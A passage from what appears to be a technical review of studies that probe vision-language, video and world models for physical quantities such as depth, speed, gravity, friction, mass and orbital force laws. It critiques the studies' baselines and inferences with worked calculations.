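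The flattened maps have a similar problem, because a probe trained on true positions learns to spread depths correctly, while the model had to draw its maps without such training. The 4B model also reversed near and far in more than half of its maps, and when given exact coordinates it judged only 53 per cent of statements correctly. Its poor maps may reflect its limited ability to draw and reason more than what it extracts from pictures.

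Interventions give some evidence that the models use the encoded depth. At layer 12, Dan swapped the encoded depths of two objects, making the change four times as large as the swap required. This reversed 7 to 9 per cent of the answers about which object was closer, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for random changes of similar size. Depth and height in the picture are so closely related in these scenes that the swap cannot show which one the models use.

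### Distances in metres

A robot usually needs distances in metres as well as their order. In *Consistent Yet Wrong*, Bhat and Yamasaki (2026) asked models for the distance between two marked regions in a picture. They used 176 pairs of regions, each seen from 2 to 10 viewpoints, giving 1,308 questions. The true distance between two regions doesn't change when the camera moves, so a model that understands the scene should give the same answer from every viewpoint. They tested whether consistent answers show that a model understands the scene, and found that models often repeated the same wrong answer.

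The average error was 6.2 metres for InternVL3-8B, 6.4 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 7.8 for a version of LLaVA, compared with 4.6 for ZoeDepth, a network that only estimates depth. None of these models is newer than 2025. Errors varied greatly by type of scene. Qwen2-VL-7B was off by about 1 metre in photographs of rooms and 16.6 metres in street scenes, where ZoeDepth was off by 8.1.

The vision-language models also favoured a few numbers. Qwen2-VL-7B gave its most common answer to 40 per cent of the questions and LLaVA to 56 per cent, while ZoeDepth's most common answer accounted for 1 per cent. The answers were as concentrated as if Qwen2-VL-7B had chosen equally often among about 7 numbers, LLaVA among about 3 and ZoeDepth among about 450 (calculated as 1/Σp², where p is the share of questions that received each answer). Rounding may explain some of this difference, since a language model tends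 to answer "2 metres" where ZoeDepth computes 2.13. It would help to know the error from always guessing one typical distance, because a model that does no better has not shown that it can measure distance.

Bhat and Yamasaki then compared activations from 512 pairs of views for which a model had given the same answer. In Qwen2-VL-7B the activations differed between views, while in SpatialRGPT, a model built for spatial questions, they were almost identical. They conclude that Qwen2-VL-7B maps different internal states to one habitual answer. But two photographs from different places should produce different activations in any network that responds to the picture, even one that answers correctly. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the activations contain a better estimate of the distance than the answer does. A distance probe could test that if it were evaluated on scenes left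 out of its training and compared with a baseline that estimates distance from the pixel measurements.

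## Speed, gravity and other quantities in video models

A photograph of a ball in mid-air shows where the ball is, but not whether it is rising or falling. Speed takes at least two frames and acceleration at least three. If the ball's height is y₁, y₂ and y₃ in three frames separated by a time Δt, then

speed ≈ (y₂ − y₁) / Δt

acceleration ≈ (y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃) / Δt²

Motion also reveals some properties of materials. A ball that drops from 1 metre and bounces back to 64 centimetres keeps √0.64 = 80 per cent of its speed at the bounce. A box that slows by 2 metres per second every second as it slides across a level floor has a friction coefficient of 2/9.8, or about 0.2.

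The ambiguity between size and distance remains in video, where it also affects speed. A ball moving at 2 metres per second, seen from 10 metres, looks the same as a ball twice as large moving at 4 metres per second, seen from 20 metres. The problem also affects friction, but not the bounce ratio, where scale cancels out.

Researchers have probed two kinds of video network, encoders and generators. An encoder turns a finished clip into activations in a single pass. Among the encoders, V-JEPA 2 learns to predict an encoded version of the hidden parts of a clip, and VideoMAE-v2 learns to reconstruct their pixels. A generator makes new clips. The generators in these studies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, working on a compressed version of the video called a latent. To probe a generator on an existing clip, researchers have to add noise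 to the clip's latent or run the generation process backwards.

### Speed before direction

Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball crossing an 8-metre floor, seen from a fixed camera 10 metres overhead. The ball moved in one of eight directions at 1 to 7 metres per second, and each clip lasted two-thirds of a second. In another 280 clips the ball started at rest and accelerated. They trained linear probes at every layer, mostly on activations averaged over the whole clip.

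The probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth in V-JEPA 2, the accuracy of probes in telling possible events from impossible ones rose from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95 per cent. These events came from IntPhys, a set of matched animations in which, for example, an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. Accuracy rose similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller versions. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

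The same jump appeared in probes for detecting shuffled frames, but not in probes for counting objects or classifying images. This may explain why direction appears later than speed. Playing a clip backwards reverses the ball's direction but not its speed, so a network could estimate speed from the length of the ball's path without encoding which end came first.

The early acceleration result has a simpler explanation, which is that a probe can predict a ball's acceleration by reading how far it went. A ball that starts at rest covers a distance of ½at², which is 0.44 metres at 2 m/s² and 2.2 metres at 10 m/s². Joseph and colleagues take the result as evidence that the network doesn't derive acceleration from velocity, but acceleration in these clips can be predicted without computing any change in velocity.

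### Testing the case against a physics engine

Some cognitive scientists think that people judge physical events with an "intuitive physics engine", a mental simulator that reuses a few variables, such as position and velocity, for many tasks. Joseph and colleagues argue that the video encoders instead spread physical information over many features and use different ones for different tasks.

One study compares the probe directions for motion and plausibility by measuring how much of the plausibility subspace lies inside the subspace for direction of motion. If the two were unrelated, the expected share would be k/1024, where k is the number of dimensions in the direction-of-motion subspace and 1,024 is the number in the full space. At layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2, k was 136, so the expected share was 13.3 per cent, and the measured share was 12.9 per cent. The study infers that the network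 does not reuse direction of motion when it distinguishes possible events from impossible ones.

That inference is too strong. An ordinary physics program could store a ball's velocity in one variable, use it to check the ball's path, and store the result, "possible" or "impossible", in another. The result would depend on velocity even though the variables were separate. A network that did the same could have orthogonal probe directions. Direction of motion would also help a plausibility probe little on the matched clips, because a clip of a ball rolling left is no more likely to show an impossible event than one of a ball rolling right.

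Another argument concerns the number of dimensions. They removed probe directions one after another, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, until new probes approached chance. In the middle layers this took roughly 40 to 50 probes for direction of motion and about 20 for plausibility. But the method can count one variable several times. Suppose two activations are

h₁ = z + e and h₂ = e

where z is the quantity of interest and e is unrelated noise. The best probe computes h₁ − h₂ = z. Removing that direction leaves h₁ + h₂ = z + 2e, and if e has a quarter of the variance of z, this still predicts z with an R² of 0.5. A second probe would succeed although the network encodes only one quantity.

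Steering had a similar result. Changing the activations along one probe's directions had little effect, while using the directions of 20 probes reduced the average error relative to the target angle from 83 to 12 degrees. However, the angle was measured with another probe, not with the network's own predictions, so the experiment shows that the network stores direction redundantly but not that it uses it.

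The attention test is more informative. At about a third of the depth, some attention heads begin to concentrate on nearby patches and frames. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to nearby parts of the clip in those layers and then measured what probes could read:

| Attention blocked | Direction, R² | Plausibility, accuracy (%) | Image classification, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
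| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

They conclude that both abilities rely on the same local processing. The table also shows that blocking can impair either ability more than the other. Blocking three time steps reduced plausibility almost to chance but left direction readable, while the combined block nearly destroyed direction but left plausibility above chance. This supports their claim of separate representations better than the angles do, but it is not decisive. The network divides a clip into only eight time steps, so blocking three on either side removes most of the clip.

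The results count against a single linear variable for direction, but not against a physics engine that stores its variables redundantly and combines them nonlinearly. A better test would be to edit the encoded direction and check whether V-JEPA 2 then predicts the ball in a different place.

V-JEPA 2 failed one test of whether its prediction error is larger for physically impossible events. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a ball falling towards a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at that height or kept falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, but V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was larger for stopping in both cases, so the error depended on the motion rather than on whether the motion was possible.

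### Gravity inside a generator

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, tested three open generators on 200 simulated clips each of rolling balls, collisions and thrown balls, varying the strength of gravity between the thrown-ball clips. They added a known amount of noise to each clip's latent, ran the generator for one step and trained ridge probes on the average activation of the patches around the ball. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the generator's input (the noisy latent and a clean first frame).

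These are the R² scores with equal amounts of signal and noise, averaged over ten layers:

| Generator | Rolling speed, activations | Rolling speed, input | Gravity, activations | Gravity, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.30 |

Probes on the video generators Wan and CogVideoX could read how a ball was rolling even when the noise was 10,000 times as strong as the signal, while the input baseline performed at chance. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the generators construct physical information during denoising.

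The generator's activations cannot contain more information about the clip than the noisy input they are computed from, but they can make that information much easier to read. Wan's latent contains about two million numbers, and even a very faint signal can be recovered when it is spread over so many. A linear probe on a local average is poor at collecting such a signal, while a network trained to remove noise is good at it.

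The gravity baseline is also weak. The probe reads patches that follow the ball's true position from the simulator. A program given the same positions could estimate gravity from three heights with the formula above and, like the pixel measurements in Dan's depth tests, would show how much of the score simple geometry can explain. The signal does seem to be concentrated near the ball, since patches that followed a mirror image of its path gave lower scores.

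Kneifl and colleagues also steered the generators. In videos where the ball would have rolled left, they pushed the activations along the probe's direction for "right". This reversed the motion more often than a text prompt did, while pushing towards "left" reversed it in none of the videos. But the edit used a separate vector for every patch in every frame, so it may have specified where a ball rolling right should appear rather than changing a general variable for direction. They could not steer the other quantities, so there is no evidence that the generators use the gravity they encode.

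### Whether generators know more than they show

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran video generators backwards from a clip to noise and probed the states along the way. Linear probes on a small version of Wan distinguished possible from impossible clips with 81 per cent accuracy, averaged over two benchmarks, compared with 71 per cent for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the clean latents scored 50 per cent. The researchers concluded that the latents contain no signal of plausibility and that the generators construct it.

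The comparison with V-JEPA 2 averages accuracy over all layers, which lowers the score of a network whose early layers are at chance. For example, a network that scored 50 per cent in the first third of its layers and 85 per cent in the rest would average 73. Results also depend on the probe. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) compared encoders with the generator LTX-Video on IntPhys2, a harder benchmark. LTX-Video was among the best with linear probes, but with probes that could compare different moments in a clip it scored 48 per cent, while the original VideoMAE scored 74.

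Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, showed that the clean latent does contain a signal of whether a clip is physically possible. Averaging a latent over time hides an object's disappearance, because the average does not depend on the order of the frames. Even a linear probe given the frames in order can fail if objects vanish in some impossible clips and appear in others, since the changes have opposite signs. Ghorbani therefore measured the absolute change between frames in each cell of a four-by-four grid. A linear probe on these values picked the possible clip from a pair 78 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the averaged latent. Accuracy on single clips was only 62 per cent when the probe also used the grid's original values, so the generator's layers may still make plausibility easier for a probe to detect.

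At every step, a diffusion model estimates the finished result from the same activations that researchers probe. If this estimate already shows the physical quantity being probed, a high probe score is not evidence of hidden knowledge. Ghorbani tested this on models that turn a sentence into the movements of a human skeleton, where physical quantities can be calculated from the joint positions in the estimate.

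A fifth of the way through generation, Ghorbani found no evidence that the best layer held information about the balance of the final motion beyond what the model's estimate contained. A linear probe on that layer predicted balance with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.78 for calculating it directly from the estimate. But when Ghorbani tuned equally flexible predictors for both, the layer scored 0.86 and the estimate 0.89, and combining them brought no improvement. The method could detect a planted signal worth only 0.005 in R².

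The rate at which jumping bodies fall was an exception. Adding a layer to the estimate raised R² from 0.35 to 0.43 early in generation, but the gain fell below 0.02 by 60 per cent of the way through. Ghorbani also found that an apparently strong gravity score (R² of 0.82) mostly reflected whether a body was floating or falling. A linear probe restricted to falling bodies reached only 0.37 in a separate set of jumps.

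These models are much simpler than video generators, so the result may not carry over. It does show a gap in the gravity experiment, because Kneifl and colleagues compared the activations with the generator's input but not with the video it was about to produce. If that video already showed the ball falling at the right rate, the activations would not contain information about gravity that was missing from the video.

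### Bounciness, viscosity and friction

Material properties are a harder test because they show only in how things move. In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected clips of bouncing balls, spreading liquids and sliding objects. For each property, they trained probes on 10,000 simulated clips and tested them on new simulated clips and 100 real ones.

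They also built an "oracle" for each property, which measures the relevant motion directly. For bounciness, it tracks the ball and compares the heights of the drop and the bounce. For viscosity, it measures how fast the liquid's area grows, since thick liquids spread slowly. For friction, it converts the video to a view from above and fits x = αt² + βt + c to the object's path. The size of the acceleration is 2|α|, so the friction coefficient is 2|α|/g.

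The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values. The three numbers in each cell are for simulated clips like those in training, simulated clips with changes such as new camera angles and lighting, and real clips.

| Method | Bounciness | Viscosity | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 0.83 |
| DynamiCrafter (generator) | 0.92 / 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.95 / 0.44 | 0.95 / 0.78 / 0.25 |
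| V-JEPA 2 (encoder) | 0.89 / 0.65 / 0.37 | 0.98 / 0.69 / 0.61 | 0.87 / 0.56 / 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 / 0.11 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.08 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.10 / 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 / 0.15 / 0.24 | −0.06 / −0.05 / 0.60 | 0.01 / 0.10 / 0.12 |

The generator and the encoder do well on familiar simulations and much worse on real clips. For friction, much of this drop comes from the probe. When Zhan and colleagues trained the probe on real clips of different objects and surfaces, the correlations rose to 0.80 for the generator and 0.73 for the encoder. The features therefore contained useful information about friction in real clips, but the probe trained on simulations did not extract it.

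GPT-4o and Gemini, which answered in words, show the opposite pattern for viscosity. Zhan and colleagues suggest that these models recognise the substance. A model that identifies maple syrup can give a high viscosity without watching it spread, but recognition doesn't help with an unfamiliar simulated liquid. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

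### What the camera and the objects give away

Some of the best scores on simulated video may depend on how the researchers set up the scene. Joseph and colleagues used a fixed overhead camera, so speed in metres per second is pixels per frame multiplied by a constant. A ball that starts at the centre and moves at 7 metres per second also runs off the floor before the clip ends. They did not test a probe on the raw frames, and with a fixed camera a probe can succeed on almost any representation.

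Speed probes transfer much less well to a new camera angle than to a new floor. Kneifl and colleagues trained a speed probe on an overhead view, used ten clips from a side view to correct its scale and offset, and then tested it on the side view. Its R² was 0.54 for Wan and 0.47 for CogVideoX, compared with about 0.9 when only the floor changed. Probes trained on the side view scored above 0.9, so speed was still readable there, but along a different direction.

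A probe can also score well by relying on appearance. Kneifl and colleagues gave all their balls the same density, so the R² of 0.96 for mass in Wan could come entirely from visible size. Their gravity score has a similar limitation. The camera stayed at roughly the same distance, so a probe needed only the ball's acceleration across the image to recover gravity. If the camera's distance also varied, the same image acceleration could result from weak gravity seen from nearby or strong gravity seen from far away. A probe could then succeed only if the network combined the motion with a cue to scale, such as an object of known size.

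## Simulated objects with hidden mass and friction

In Kneifl and colleagues' videos, a ball's size could reveal its mass. Researchers can remove this cue in a simulator by setting each object's mass and friction independently of its appearance. A network can then learn about them only from how the object moves. Researchers can also replay a scene with a different push and check whether the network's forecast changes in the same way as the simulated motion.

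### What a slide reveals

Suppose a puck of mass M moving at speed u hits a resting box of mass m head-on. The box moves off at speed

v = (1 + e)Mu / (M + m)

where e measures how bouncy the collision is. Friction then slows the box at a rate μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so it slides a distance

d = v² / (2μg) = u² × (1 + e)²M² / (2μg(M + m)²)

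For a given box and puck, everything after u² is constant if e doesn't change with speed. Without knowing the mass or the friction, we can therefore predict that a box that slides 10 centimetres when hit at 0.45 metres per second will slide 10 × (0.75/0.45)² ≈ 28 centimetres when hit at 0.75 metres per second.

The distance a box slides doesn't reveal its mass and friction either. Suppose the puck weighs 1 kilogram and the collision is perfectly elastic (e = 1). A puck moving at 0.45 metres per second launches a 0.25-kilogram box at 0.72 metres per second and a 0.5-kilogram box at 0.60. If their friction coefficients are 0.26 and 0.18, both boxes slide 10 centimetres. A faster strike with the same puck doesn't distinguish them, because both then slide 28 centimetres.

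Timing distinguishes the two boxes, because the lighter one stops after 0.28 seconds and the heavier one after 0.33. The rate of slowing gives the friction, and the speed just after the collision gives the mass if the puck's mass and the bounciness are known. A different puck would also distinguish them. A 2-kilogram puck at 0.45 metres per second would send the lighter box 12 centimetres and the heavier one 14.

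### Two strikes and a prediction

Mehta and Baviskar built their CALIPER test around strikes of this kind. Each of its 2,000 simulated episodes has a box with a mass between 0.15 and 0.75 kilograms and a friction coefficient between 0.12 and 0.32. Two calibration clips show a puck hitting the box, at 0.45 and 0.75 metres per second, and the box sliding afterwards. In a third clip, the puck moves at a new speed and the clip stops at the moment of contact. A frozen network turns each clip into a list of numbers. A ridge regression then uses these lists and the puck's speed in the third clip to predict the logarithm of the distance the box slides after the third hit.

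The swap test replaces a box's calibration clips with clips of another box. If the prediction stays accurate, it did not depend on how the original box moved.

Mehta and Baviskar ran the test in two scenes. The clean scene has a fixed camera and nothing on the table except the box and puck. In the varied scene, the camera position, lighting, floor colour and two extra objects change from clip to clip. They compared eight inputs to the regression. Two come from video encoders (V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE), and three come from encoders that process one frame at a time (VC-1, R3M and DINOv2). The other three are the output of an untrained image network, the raw pixels, and the differences between frames.

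The last column gives the median miss in the varied scene on a simple control task. The regression was used to calculate the puck speed that should send the box a given distance, and the simulator then ran the strike.

| Input to the regression | Clean scene, R² | Varied scene, R² | Miss (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.995 | 0.974 | 4.0 |
| Frame differences | 0.996 | 0.944 | 5.7 |
| VideoMAE | 0.994 | 0.912 | 7.1 |
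| Raw pixels | 0.996 | 0.861 | 8.5 |
| VC-1 | 0.985 | 0.712 | 13.2 |
| R3M | 0.990 | 0.703 | 12.7 |
| DINOv2 | 0.980 | 0.673 | 13.5 |
| Untrained network | 0.977 | 0.476 | 19.6 |

In the clean scene, all eight scores were within 0.020 of each other, too close to rank the networks. With a fixed camera, the box's position in the picture directly gives the slide distance, and even an untrained network preserves that information. In the varied scene, the scores differed by up to 0.498. The untrained network did no better than a regression given only the puck's speed, which had an R² of 0.514 and an error of 19.0 millimetres. With another box's calibration clips, every score was about 0.5 in both scenes, so the good predictions depended on seeing the box's own slides.

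The ranking in the varied scene mostly shows how well each input preserves distance when the camera moves, although Mehta and Baviskar describe it as reflecting physical inference. The regression needs only the distances the box slid before. When they gave it the true distances of the two calibration slides, it reached an R² of 0.992, slightly higher than the 0.988 it reached with the true mass and friction. Frame differences, which involve no learning, beat every trained network except V-JEPA 2. Mehta and Baviskar suspect that the camera changes were too small to obscure the box's motion in the frame differences.

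They also checked their own earlier benchmark, which changed one property at a time and measured how much each network's activations changed. In 13 of its 20 combinations of task and property, changing the property barely affected the outcome. In two of the tasks, for example, the object fell freely, and neither mass nor friction affects free fall. They found that one column of results labelled as a physics-aware world model came from random weights, because the software had silently replaced a missing model with an untrained one.

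### Probes that depend on the scene

Mehta and Baviskar also probed the calibration clips for mass and friction. Joining the frames of a clip end to end instead of averaging them raised the R² of the untrained network's friction probe from 0.361 to 0.672. VC-1 and DINOv2 scored lower with the same treatment, at 0.633 and 0.451. The untrained network's predictions of the slide did not improve. Based on the sliding equations, this difference may arise because friction affects the timing of a slide, and averaging discards the order of the frames.

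They then erased mass from each input and refitted the regression. In the clean scene, a probe could read mass from both raw pixels and frame differences with an R² of about 0.98. Erasing mass lowered the R² of the slide prediction by 0.001 for raw pixels and 0.306 for frame differences. In the varied scene, the same erasure lowered the R² for raw pixels by 0.350. Removing random directions never lowered the R² by more than 0.006.

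The loss of only 0.001 suggests that the erasure was incomplete, not that the regression didn't need mass. Slide distance depends on mass, so a linear regression must lose accuracy if its input has no linear trace of mass left. Mehta and Baviskar's explanation supports this, since they say that raw pixels record the box's position in every frame and that mass therefore remains recoverable after an erasure. But they also say that they repeated the erasure until a probe performed at chance, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

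These erasures also test only the researchers' fitted regression. They would have to examine the network's own forecasts to find out whether it uses mass itself.

### Mass, drag and stiffness in PokeWorld

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, ran such a test. In their simulated environment, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object around a two-dimensional arena. Every object looks the same, but its mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k change from episode to episode. Its velocity v follows

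m dv/dt = F − γmv + W

where W is the force from any wall it hits and F is the force from the finger. The size of F is kδ^1.5, where δ is how far the finger presses into the object.

Each quantity shows up in a different part of the motion. When the object glides freely, F and W are zero, the mass cancels out, and the speed decays as

v(t) = v(0)e^(−γt)

An object released at a speed of 1 travels (1 − e^(−0.8γ))/γ in 0.8 seconds. This distance is 0.66 at the lowest drag in the data and 0.24 at the highest. Mass determines how much speed a push produces. Stiffness determines how high and brief the force peak is at contact, but it hardly affects where the object goes.

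A low probe score might only mean that the observations contain too little information. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a separate small network to estimate each quantity directly from 16 time steps of observations, and used its score as a reference for how well the quantity could be recovered. On clips in which the finger touched the object, the reference R² was 0.71 for mass, 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness. On free glides, it was 0.99 for drag, using the frames alone.

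### Predicting touch

The world models encode each time step as a list of numbers and learn to predict the lists 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead, given the finger's actions. Tan and colleagues varied which senses a model received and which it also had to predict. In the table, "Finger" means the finger's position and velocity, and the scores are the R² of linear probes on clips with contact.

| Model receives | Model also predicts | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
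|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | – | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Vision, finger, touch | – | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Vision | Finger | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Vision | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Vision, finger, touch | Finger, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Recovery reference (vision, finger, touch) | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Stiffness could be decoded from a model trained to predict touch, even when the model didn't receive touch as input, but not from a model that received touch without having to predict it. Training rewards a model for keeping information only if it improves the model's predictions. Stiffness barely changes the next frames, so a model that predicts only its own encoding of those frames can discard information about stiffness.

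Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the weight given to moments of contact in the touch loss. As they cut the weight from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. This is strong evidence that the prediction target caused the difference, although they ran the test with only one random seed.

A quantity may be recoverable even when the recovery reference scores poorly on it. The model that received only vision scored 0.43 on stiffness, which must come from the frames and the actions, but the reference scored −0.03 with the same inputs. The reference used the object's path from the frames but not the finger's, and the finger's recoil may reveal stiffness.

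The velocity score also depended on how far ahead the models predicted. Velocity barely affects the next frame but has a large effect on a frame 16 steps later. In one setting, models that predicted only the next step had a velocity score of 0.30, compared with 0.64 for models that also predicted further ahead.

Recordings from a real robot gave a similar result for force. A probe could read the current force from an untrained network that received force as an input, with an R² of 0.91 on new tasks. Training the network to predict only its own encoding of future time steps lowered the R² to −0.16, while training it to predict force as well kept the R² at 0.88. The recordings include no measured masses or stiffnesses, so they don't show whether a real robot's model learns hidden properties.

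### Readable drag and the drag in a forecast

To measure whether a forecast depends on a quantity, Tan and colleagues compared two slopes:

S = (change in the forecast per unit of the quantity) / (change in the true outcome per unit of the quantity)

They controlled for the starting conditions and the other hidden quantities. If an extra unit of drag shortens the true glide by 10 centimetres and the forecast glide by 2 centimetres, S is 0.2. S is 0 if the forecast doesn't change with drag, and negative if it changes in the wrong direction.

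On free glides, the model that received and predicted every sense had an S of 1.04 for drag, which is almost exactly right, even though the probe for drag had scored only 0.12 on clips with contact. Tan and colleagues cite this as a case where a model's forecasts reflect a quantity that a probe recovers poorly. The probe did much better on glides, though still well below the reference, so the contrast is smaller than these two figures suggest.

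The model's forecasts of glides may also reflect drag without the model storing drag as a property of the object. The clip already shows the object slowing down, and continuing that slowdown gives the right forecast for any drag. When Tan and colleagues started the forecast just as the finger let go of the object, the same model had no recent glide to continue. Its S was then between −0.06 and −0.01, meaning that its forecast did not respond to drag.

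The opposite mismatch also occurred. Tan and colleagues trained another model with extra targets that expose each hidden quantity, such as the change in the logarithm of the object's speed during a glide, which is proportional to the drag. A probe could then read drag from glides almost perfectly, but the model's forecast glides got longer as drag increased. A planner relying on these forecasts would expect the objects with the most drag to go furthest, even though the probe result suggests that the model understands drag.

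For mass, the extra targets raised the probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48 at the start of a push. The S for the predicted effect of the push rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the error didn't fall. Tan and colleagues then froze the model and trained a new output network on top of it to predict the effect of the push instead of the encoding of a future frame. This reduced the error from 0.34 to 0.19, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the score for predicting no effect. They conclude that the output network's training objective limits accuracy more than the contents of the activations do.

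But the model without the extra targets had the same error of 0.19, and its S for mass was only 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the model with them. The lower error therefore came mostly from predicting pushes better in general. Average error could not distinguish a model that took mass into account from one that almost ignored it.

Gao and Xu (2026) give a related example with a visible quantity in *Fast LeWorldModel*. They compared their new world model with an older one on a task of pushing a block into position. A linear probe read the block's angle less accurately from the new model, with a correlation of 0.83 instead of 0.90, but both models succeeded at the task 96 per cent of the time. A nonlinear probe read the angle slightly better from the new model, so the linear probe score alone would have made the new model look worse than it was.

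### Orbits without a force law

Two laws of force can produce the same orbit, just as two boxes with different masses and friction can slide the same distance. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity, which weakens with the square of distance, with a spring-like pull that grows in proportion to distance. If both pull equally hard at a distance of 1, an object can follow the same circular orbit at that distance under either law. No recording of this orbit, however long, is enough to identify the law. Releasing the object at rest from a distance of 2 distinguishes the laws, because its acceleration is then 1/4 under gravity and 2 under the spring-like pull.

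A network can also fail to learn the law even when its training data are enough to distinguish it from the alternatives. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Most of the orbits were ellipses. In an average orbit, the planet's distance from its star varied by a factor of about 1.6 and the force between them by a factor of about 2.5. The transformer predicted the planets' positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

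Vafa and colleagues then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests what a model has learned by how it generalises from a small amount of new data. Unlike an ordinary probe, it retrains the network itself. They fine-tuned the transformer on forces at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. A simple method that looked up the most similar known cases, using the true positions, velocities and masses, predicted them well.

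Next, they fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The search found five different formulas for the transformer's predictions in five samples, none of them close to this law. For the look-up method, it found Newton's law every time.

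Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer behaves as though it used a different law for each sample. However, they drew the five samples at random from the same test set and used the same fine-tuned model for all of them. The model's pattern of predictions was therefore the same throughout, so the differences between the formulas must come from the search fitting noise. One of the formulas, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), gives practically the same value, 0.54, for all the planets, because they weigh at most about a thousandth as much as the Sun. The result is good evidence that the fine-tuned predictions don't follow Newton's law, but not that the transformer contains several different laws.

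They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. Current models are much stronger, so this small test is little evidence about them.

### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the fine-tuning damaged what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and trained a linear probe on the frozen network. In systems outside the training range, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Among the neurons that fine-tuning had changed most,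 the best correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass stayed the same.

They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This may explain the poor force predictions for our solar system, but not the failed search for a force law, for which Vafa and colleagues used 9,000 systems with stars from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the Sun.

A correlation of 0.91 is also far from showing that the network encodes Newton's law. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 2, distance has a correlation of −0.96 with 1/r², so a probe that read only distance could score just as well over that range. Internò and colleagues ran their own symbolic regression and found a formula that adds 1/r² to another term. In Newton's law, the star's mass multiplies 1/r², so doubling the mass doubles the force at every distance, which isn't true of their formula.

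The two groups also measured different things, so both results can be true. The frozen probe shows that the network carries information about force, while the fine-tuning results show that the network doesn't readily build on this information when it learns a new task. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovas badly. A linear probe's estimates of the gas's energy had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. Full fine-tuning raised this to 0.71, so most of what the higher score measured was learned during fine-tuning.

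### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in how Vafa and colleagues had trained the transformer. Its input divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own randomly initialised embedding, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. In the trained model, a linear probe on these embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86. If coordinates are spread evenly from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), that R² corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU.

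Liu and colleagues call such a poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because the force depends on distance. But a transformer that predicts positions almost perfectly must encode them more accurately somewhere, and Internò and colleagues, using a frozen probe, found information about force in a later layer. The embeddings may have made gravity harder to learn, but not impossible.

They then trained new transformers on unbinned coordinates and added noise to the inputs to keep errors from building up. This improved the predictions, but the result still depended on how many past positions the model could see. The table gives the R² of linear probes for the force and for the shape and orientation of the ellipse.

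| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them with a force. The Keplerian model predicted orbits more accurately, although the force was easier to read from the Newtonian model.

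The Newtonian result is partly a consequence of the set-up. With positions r₁, r₂ and r₃ at equal intervals Δt, the acceleration is roughly

(r₁ − 2r₂ + r₃) / Δt²

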